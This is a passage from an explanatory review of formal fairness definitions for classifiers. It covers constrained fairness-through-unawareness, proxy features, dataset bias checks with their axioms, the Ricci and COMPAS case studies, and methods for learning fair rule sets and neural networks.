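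Cooper and Bousdira show why they discard some explanations with the example of a company where only women can take three months of parental leave. Suppose the company gives bonuses only to men, and refuses one to a woman who has taken this leave. "Took the leave" guarantees a refusal, since everyone who took it is a woman, and it doesn't mention gender. But "woman" covers all these employees and every other woman, so Cooper and Bousdira discard the explanation about leave. The only explanation left is "woman", so the decision is unfair. The twin test would miss this because it would need a man who took the leave, which is impossible at this company.

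Constraints can also reverse a verdict. An adoption agency considers whether each of two prospective parents is the same race as the child, and whether the parents are the same race as each other. Cooper and Bousdira assume that the agency may favour parents of the child's race but must not discriminate against mixed-race couples, so the only protected feature is whether the parents are the same race as each other. The agency approves a couple if both parents match the child, or if neither does but they match each other.

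The agency's approval of a couple who both match the child's race is unfair, although the match seems to be a fair explanation for it. If any two of the three comparisons show the same race, the third must too, so the agency's rule amounts to approving all same-race couples and no others. "The parents are of the same race" therefore covers more cases than "both match the child" and replaces it as the explanation.

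Ignoring constraints can also make a fair decision look unfair. Suppose a free training course is open to people who are neither employed nor on maternity leave, and maternity leave is protected. Only employed people can be on maternity leave, so "not employed" is enough to explain why someone was accepted, and the decision is fair. If that constraint is ignored, the explanation needs both facts, including the protected one, and the decision looks unfair.

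Cooper and Bousdira compare three fairness requirements for a whole model: constrained FTU, existential fairness of every decision and universal fairness of every decision. They prove that the three are equivalent when no constraint links protected features to unprotected ones. When such links exist, universal fairness still implies existential fairness, which implies constrained FTU, but neither implication holds in reverse.

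One of their examples passes constrained FTU without being existentially fair. A company lets employees work from home if they recently took parental leave, except for part-timers who took it both before and after the birth. The rule doesn't use gender, but women who give birth there must take both periods of leave, and part-time men aren't allowed to take both. The exception therefore excludes every part-time mother but no part-time father. The only explanation for refusing such a mother is "woman and part-time".

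If the adoption agency instead approves only couples in which both parents match the child, every decision has a fair explanation. But "the parents are of different races" also explains every refusal of a mixed-race couple, so the rule is existentially but not universally fair. Cooper and Bousdira say the choice between these standards depends on the application. They point out that approving couples in which at least one parent matches the child would be universally fair.

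These distinctions make checking harder. The table combines their results with those of Ignatiev and colleagues. Entries not marked "complete" are upper bounds, so those problems may be easier than the table indicates.

| Question | Without constraints | With constraints |
|---|---|---|
| Does this decision have a fair explanation? | coNP | Σ₃ᵖ |
| Are all explanations of this decision fair? | Π₂ᵖ | Π₃ᵖ |
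| Do twins always get the same output? | coNP-complete | coNP-complete |
| Does every decision have a fair explanation? | coNP-complete | Π₄ᵖ |
| Are all explanations of all decisions fair? | coNP-complete | Π₃ᵖ |

Classes 3 and 4 allow longer chains of "for every" and "there is". Problems in these classes need solvers that handle such chains directly, and Cooper and Bousdira concede that the computation required makes their definitions hard to apply.

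To prove that constrained FTU is coNP-complete, Cooper and Bousdira take any DNF formula and build a classifier with one protected yes/no feature. The classifier outputs 1 if that feature is 1, and the value of the formula if it is 0. Twins always get the same output exactly when the formula is always true, and checking whether a DNF formula is always true is a standard coNP-complete problem.

They also show that, roughly, passing constrained FTU for an applicant guarantees a fair explanation if the applicant's unprotected features don't reveal any protected one. This condition depends only on the constraints, so an auditor can check it before seeing any model and reserve the computationally intensive test for applicants who don't meet it.

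### Finding stand-in features in one decision

Sonna and Grastien use constraints to detect features that stand in for a protected one. They define a feature as a stand-in for gender if, in some context, learning its value reveals a gender that was otherwise unknown. In their car loan example, no applicant is a single woman, so learning that an applicant is single reveals that he is a man.

To check a decision, the auditor takes an explanation that omits gender and checks whether it could match both men and women who satisfy the constraints. If it could match only one gender, Sonna and Grastien treat the explanation as biased. A decision is biased if every one of its explanations either contains gender or fails this check. Yahya, the single man who wants a car loan, has a good rating whose explanation fails this check.

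However, Sonna and Grastien judge his treatment fair. They look for a counterpart to his explanation among women, keeping its conditions on age, savings and the duration of the last credit but replacing "single and wants a car" with "not single". The model also rates women who meet these conditions as good risks. They conclude that fairness may sometimes require an explanation to include gender or a stand-in for it, because the same ability to repay can show up differently in men and women.

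This conclusion depends on the matching between the groups, which the researchers assume rather than derive from evidence. The example doesn't show that a woman who isn't single is as creditworthy as a single man who wants a car. The method also handles only one protected yes/no feature, and the researchers have tried it only on a few examples with a single-layer neural network.

The constraints are another weak point. The rule about single women and car loans came from the dataset, and a pattern among past applicants doesn't rule out exceptions. Hawa, whose explanation they work out in the same paper, is a single woman who wants a car loan.

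## Checking training data and learning a fair model

The two-copy test and the study of explanations both start from a trained model. Ignatiev and colleagues also applied their definition of fairness to training data. They call a dataset biased if two of its rows agree on all unprotected features but differ in both protected features and class.

### The dataset check

A program can check for such a pair in time proportional to the number of rows. It groups rows that have the same unprotected values and records the classes and protected values in each group. If any group has more than one class and more than one protected value, the dataset is biased.

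If a group contains two classes and two genders, it must contain a pair of rows that differ in both. The group has two rows with different classes. If their genders also differ, they are such a pair. If they have the same gender, a third row has the other gender, and it forms such a pair with whichever of the first two rows has a different class from its own.

The data on the five hiking students pass the check because every group has only one row. Suppose we add a sixth student, e6, whose conditions match e1's (sunny, no wind, no classes, no exams) but who has gender 0 and doesn't enjoy the hike. The data are now biased. The tree that tests only gender still classifies all six students correctly, but a fair model must make the same prediction for e1 and e6, so it can classify at most five correctly.

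The verdict is harder to interpret when a dataset is inconsistent, meaning that two rows with identical features have different classes. Ignatiev and colleagues add two students under e1's conditions: e7, who has gender 1 and doesn't enjoy the hike, and e8, who has gender 0 and does. Each gender now has one student who enjoys the hike under these conditions and one who doesn't, but the data still count as biased because they contain e1 and e6. The team considered a definition that would not count such a group as biased, but rejected it because of the axioms they wanted a test to satisfy.

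### The case for FTU from axioms

They list five properties that a test for dataset bias should have:

- Coding-independence: the verdict doesn't change if someone renames values or classes, or merges two protected features (or two unprotected ones) into one.
- Lack of arbitrariness: data in which everyone has the same protected values are never biased. Data about people of one race can't show racial bias.
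- Monotonicity: removing an unprotected feature never makes biased data unbiased.
- Simplicity: two rows are enough to prove bias.
- Discernment: the test finds at least one dataset biased, and clears at least one in which both the classes and the protected values vary.

Ignatiev and colleagues prove that only FTU has all five properties. Coding-independence lets us merge the unprotected features into a single value x and the protected ones into a single value y, and it limits a test to checking whether two values are equal. Simplicity means the test compares two rows with different classes. Lack of arbitrariness means these rows must also differ in y.

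The two rows must have the same x, which is the FTU condition. A test that ignored x would find bias in every dataset where classes and protected values both vary, which violates discernment. A test that required different values of x would violate monotonicity, because deleting all the unprotected features would remove the bias.

Monotonicity also rules out the definition under which the data on the four students would have counted as unbiased. Suppose that only students of gender 1 enjoy the hike on calm days, and only students of gender 0 enjoy it on windy days. If we delete the wind column, each gender has both outcomes, and the data would no longer count as biased under the rejected definition.

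The formula for the simplicity axiom requires every biased dataset to contain a biased pair. The proof also relies on the converse, that any dataset containing a biased pair is biased. The informal version of the axiom implies the converse, but the formula doesn't, and without it some odd variants of FTU also satisfy all five axioms.

Simplicity is the hardest axiom to accept. Suppose a company hires 90 of 100 men and 10 of 100 women, and no two applicants have the same qualifications. No pair of rows shows bias, so the data counts as unbiased under FTU. A court would probably investigate further. Courts use statistical tests to decide whether a practice affects groups differently enough to need more scrutiny, according to *Limitations of the “Four-Fifths” Rule* (Raghavan and Kim, 2026).

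Ignatiev and colleagues concede that simplicity is restrictive and defend it only for explainable AI. They avoid statistics because the rows may not be a representative sample. For example, a teacher might have chosen them to cover extreme cases. This is a good reason to ignore rates in teaching examples, but a weaker one when the rows record everyone who applied for a job.

### How an irrelevant column can hide bias

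FTU lacks a sixth property that also seems reasonable, which is that adding a feature irrelevant to the decision, such as shoe size, shouldn't change the verdict. If a bank adds account numbers as an unprotected feature, no two customers share all their unprotected values, so the data pass the test no matter how the bank treated women. Since FTU is the only test with the other five properties, no test can have all six. Ignatiev and colleagues leave the automatic detection of irrelevant features to future research.

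They also write that any model would satisfy FTU if account numbers were included. This is a mistake. Including account numbers guarantees a pass only when checking a dataset, where no two people share a number. The two-copy test can compare hypothetical people who have the same account number and differ only in gender, so a model that refuses all women would still fail it.

The problem matters for the paper's results on real datasets:

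| Dataset | Rows | Yes/no features | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 14,113 | 65 | biased |
| Compas | 6,172 | 46 | biased |
| German | 1,000 | 1,073 | not biased |
| Ricci | 118 | 235 | not biased |

Each verdict applies to all the protected features in its dataset. The two biased datasets have more than a hundred rows per feature, so many people probably share the same unprotected values. The other two have fewer rows than features, so there are few people to compare. The verdicts may therefore reflect how detailed the records are as much as how anyone treated the people in them.

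### The Ricci case

The Ricci data come from promotion exams that 118 firefighters took in New Haven, Connecticut, in 2003. A public copy, OpenML's *ricci_vs_destefano* (2020), lists each firefighter's race, the position they wanted, and their oral, written and combined scores. Firefighters passed if their combined score was at least 70. The class to predict splits the firefighters into groups of 56 and 62, matching the numbers who passed and failed.

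Two firefighters with the same combined score therefore always have the same class, whatever their race, so the dataset check could not have found bias here. The 118 people also have 113 different combined scores, so almost no one shares a score with anyone else.

The pass rates, which appear in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), look very different by race:

| Exam | White | Black | Hispanic |
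|---|---|---|---|
| Captain | 64% | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| Lieutenant | 58.1% | 31.6% | 20% |

US regulators generally treat a group's rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is below 80% of the highest group's rate. Here the minority rates were roughly half the white rates or lower. If the city had accepted the results, it could not have considered any black candidate for the positions then vacant. The city threw the results out, and 17 white firefighters and one Hispanic firefighter sued.

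They won in the U.S. Supreme Court, which ruled that discarding the results because of race was itself discrimination, since the city had no strong evidence that using them would have been illegal. The gap in pass rates was enough to start a legal case against the exams, but the city would have been liable only if the exams were not relevant to the job, or if it had refused an equally valid alternative that disadvantaged minorities less.

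One suggested alternative was to change the weights in the combined score, which were 60% for the written exam and 40% for the oral exam. With weights of 30% and 70%, the city could have considered three black candidates for the vacancies. The court found no evidence that these weights would have been equally valid. The dataset check can't test whether other weights would be equally valid, because it treats the combined score as a legitimate reason for a difference.

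### What the Compas verdict shows

COMPAS is a commercial program that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. The class in the Compas data is whether a defendant reoffended within two years, not the score that COMPAS gave. The bias that Ignatiev and colleagues found in the data therefore doesn't confirm the program's well-known bias, contrary to what they write. A biased pair consists of two defendants with the same unprotected features but a different race or sex, only one of whom reoffended. The COMPAS score seems to be among the unprotected features, but by monotonicity the data would still be biased without it.

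ProPublica, which collected the data, did test the COMPAS scores in *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*. Its analysis took the score as the outcome and controlled for prior crimes, later reoffending, age and gender. Black defendants were 45% more likely than white defendants to get a higher score. This is evidence about the program, but of the statistical kind that the simplicity axiom excludes.

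The data also contain errors. ProPublica checked a random sample of 400 cases and found an error rate of 3.75% in matching scores to criminal records. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) reports that the journalists applied a two-year cut-off to people who didn't reoffend but not to those who did, which would inflate the share of reoffenders. One wrong record can be enough to make a dataset biased under FTU. The Compas data probably contain many biased pairs, but the check stops at the first.

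### Learning a fair set of rules

If the training data are consistent and unbiased, a developer can learn a fair model by deleting the protected features and using any learning program. No two rows contradict each other after the deletion, so a model can still fit the training data perfectly.

If the data are biased, deleting the protected features leaves some groups of identical rows with different classes. A fair model has to predict the same class for every row in a group, and predicting the majority class produces the fewest errors. Ignatiev and colleagues therefore remove the minority rows from each conflicting group, choosing at random if there is a tie, and learn a model from the rest. They prove that no fair model can be more accurate on the original training data.

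They wanted models that people can read, so they chose decision sets, which are classifiers written as if-then rules. They adapted an existing method in which a SAT solver searches for N rules that predict one class. For each rule, the solver decides which features to skip and which value to require for each of the others. Its choices must meet three conditions:

- Every rule uses at least one feature.
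- Every positive row satisfies at least one rule.
- No negative row satisfies any rule.

To make the model fair, the team adds a constraint that no rule may use a protected feature. Without this constraint, the solver could return the single rule "gender is 1" on the original hiking data. With gender excluded, it can return "sunny and no classes". The rule needs both parts because "sunny" alone also covers e3, and "no classes" alone also covers e2 and e4.

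This is the old version of FTU again, and it doesn't need a solver. A solver is useful for finding the smallest set of rules that fits the data.

Even the smallest set may be too long to read, so the team also lets the solver misclassify some negative rows in exchange for fewer or shorter rules. Their formula caps these errors at τ times the number of negative rows, where τ is supposed to be the target accuracy. As printed, a target of 95% would allow 95% of the negative rows to be misclassified, so the cap should use 1 − τ. An implication in the same part of the formula is also reversed, which would let the solver leave errors uncounted. Both mistakes are easy to fix, and they may not have affected the experiments.

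### The accuracy of the fair rules

For Ricci, the solver found two rules that classify every firefighter correctly without using race, but they contain 68 conditions in total. A shorter set has four rules, seven conditions and an accuracy of 97.5%. The actual pass mark, a combined score of at least 70, is better than both sets because it classifies every firefighter correctly with only one condition.

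The rules are probably long because of how the team encoded the scores. The data contain 81 different oral scores, 37 written scores and 113 combined scores, which add up to 231 of the 235 yes/no features. If each feature represents one exact score, a rule can't state a pass mark and has to deal with the scores one by one. The shorter set uses cut-offs, so the team seems to have encoded the scores differently for it.

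For Compas, no fair model can exceed 69.73% accuracy on the training data. Predicting that nobody will reoffend is right for 54.5% of the defendants, since 2,809 of the 6,172 reoffended. The rule sets that reach the maximum have at least a few hundred conditions. Ignatiev and colleagues also give a set of five short rules that is 66.32% accurate.

Those five rules seem to contain an error. As printed, they predict reoffending only for people with at least 18 prior offences. To get from 54.5% to 66.32%, the rules would have to cover at least 730 such people, or about 12% of the defendants. That seems far too many, so the printed cut-off is probably wrong.

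A fair model must get 30% of Compas cases wrong, but some of those errors come from inconsistencies in the data, which prevent even a model that uses race and sex from being perfect. The accuracy lost to fairness is the difference between the best accuracy possible with the protected features and the best possible without them. The 2020 paper gives only the best accuracy without them.

A fair model can be as accurate as an unfair one even when the data are biased. With e6, e7 and e8 added, the hiking data have eight rows, and four of them share the same conditions. A model can get at most two of those four right, even if it uses gender, because each gender has one student who enjoys the hike and one who doesn't. The maximum is therefore six out of eight, whether or not the model is fair.

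The team didn't report rule sets for Adult or German because learning them seemed too difficult. The accuracy figures describe how well rules can fit the training data, so accuracy on new cases could be lower.

### Later methods for training fair models

Many later exact methods aim for equal rates between groups instead of FTU. Deleting gender doesn't guarantee equal rates, so these methods need a solver to make the model fair. Vidal and Ferry describe solvers that find the most accurate decision tree, rule list or scoring system that keeps the difference between groups within a limit. One of the methods they cover is FairCORELS, which Mohamed Siala, a co-author of the 2020 paper, helped develop. It searches for rule lists with the best trade-offs between accuracy and a chosen statistical measure of fairness.

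Other researchers have applied the comparison of twins to neural networks. Vidal and Ferry describe PROF (2025), which repairs a trained network in two stages. It first adjusts the earlier layers so that the network computes similar internal values for similar people, then uses an optimisation solver to choose changes to the final layer.

In *Correct-By-Construction*, Zhang and Sun (2025) try to keep a network fair throughout training. They start with weights close to zero, so that the network barely responds to any feature. An existing verifier proved all six of their starting networks fair, in 2 to 38 minutes each. Trained networks are much harder to verify. On one income model with about 85% accuracy, the same verifier spent almost three hours on 21 of 16,000 parts of the input space. It found 15 of them unfair and could not decide whether the other six were fair.

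During training, they randomly change some people's protected values. They calculate how often to do this so that the effects of the protected feature on the network should cancel out on average. They then measure accuracy on people the network hasn't seen, and check whether changing the protected feature alters each person's result. The table gives four of their nine comparisons.

| Data and protected feature | Twins treated alike, ordinary training | Accuracy, ordinary training | Accuracy, fair training |
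|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, gender | 96.36% | 83.30% | 83.23% |
| German, gender | 87.00% | 75.50% | 75.00% |
| Law school, gender | 25.60% | 84.41% | 84.40% |
| Compas, race | 90.11% | 72.53% | 67.75% |

With fair training, everyone in the test data got the same result as their twins. Accuracy fell by at most half a percentage point in every comparison except Compas, where it fell by almost five points. Training on the Adult data took 2% longer than usual.

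Zhang and Sun's main theorem is that a fair network is *expected* to remain fair after an update, meaning on average over the random replacements. This is weaker than their description of the trained networks as proven fair, because a particular trained network could still have a witness against it. They ran the verifier on the starting networks but checked the finished ones only on the test data.

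They also don't compare their method with leaving out the protected feature, which guarantees FTU without a verifier, so their results don't show whether the new method is more accurate.
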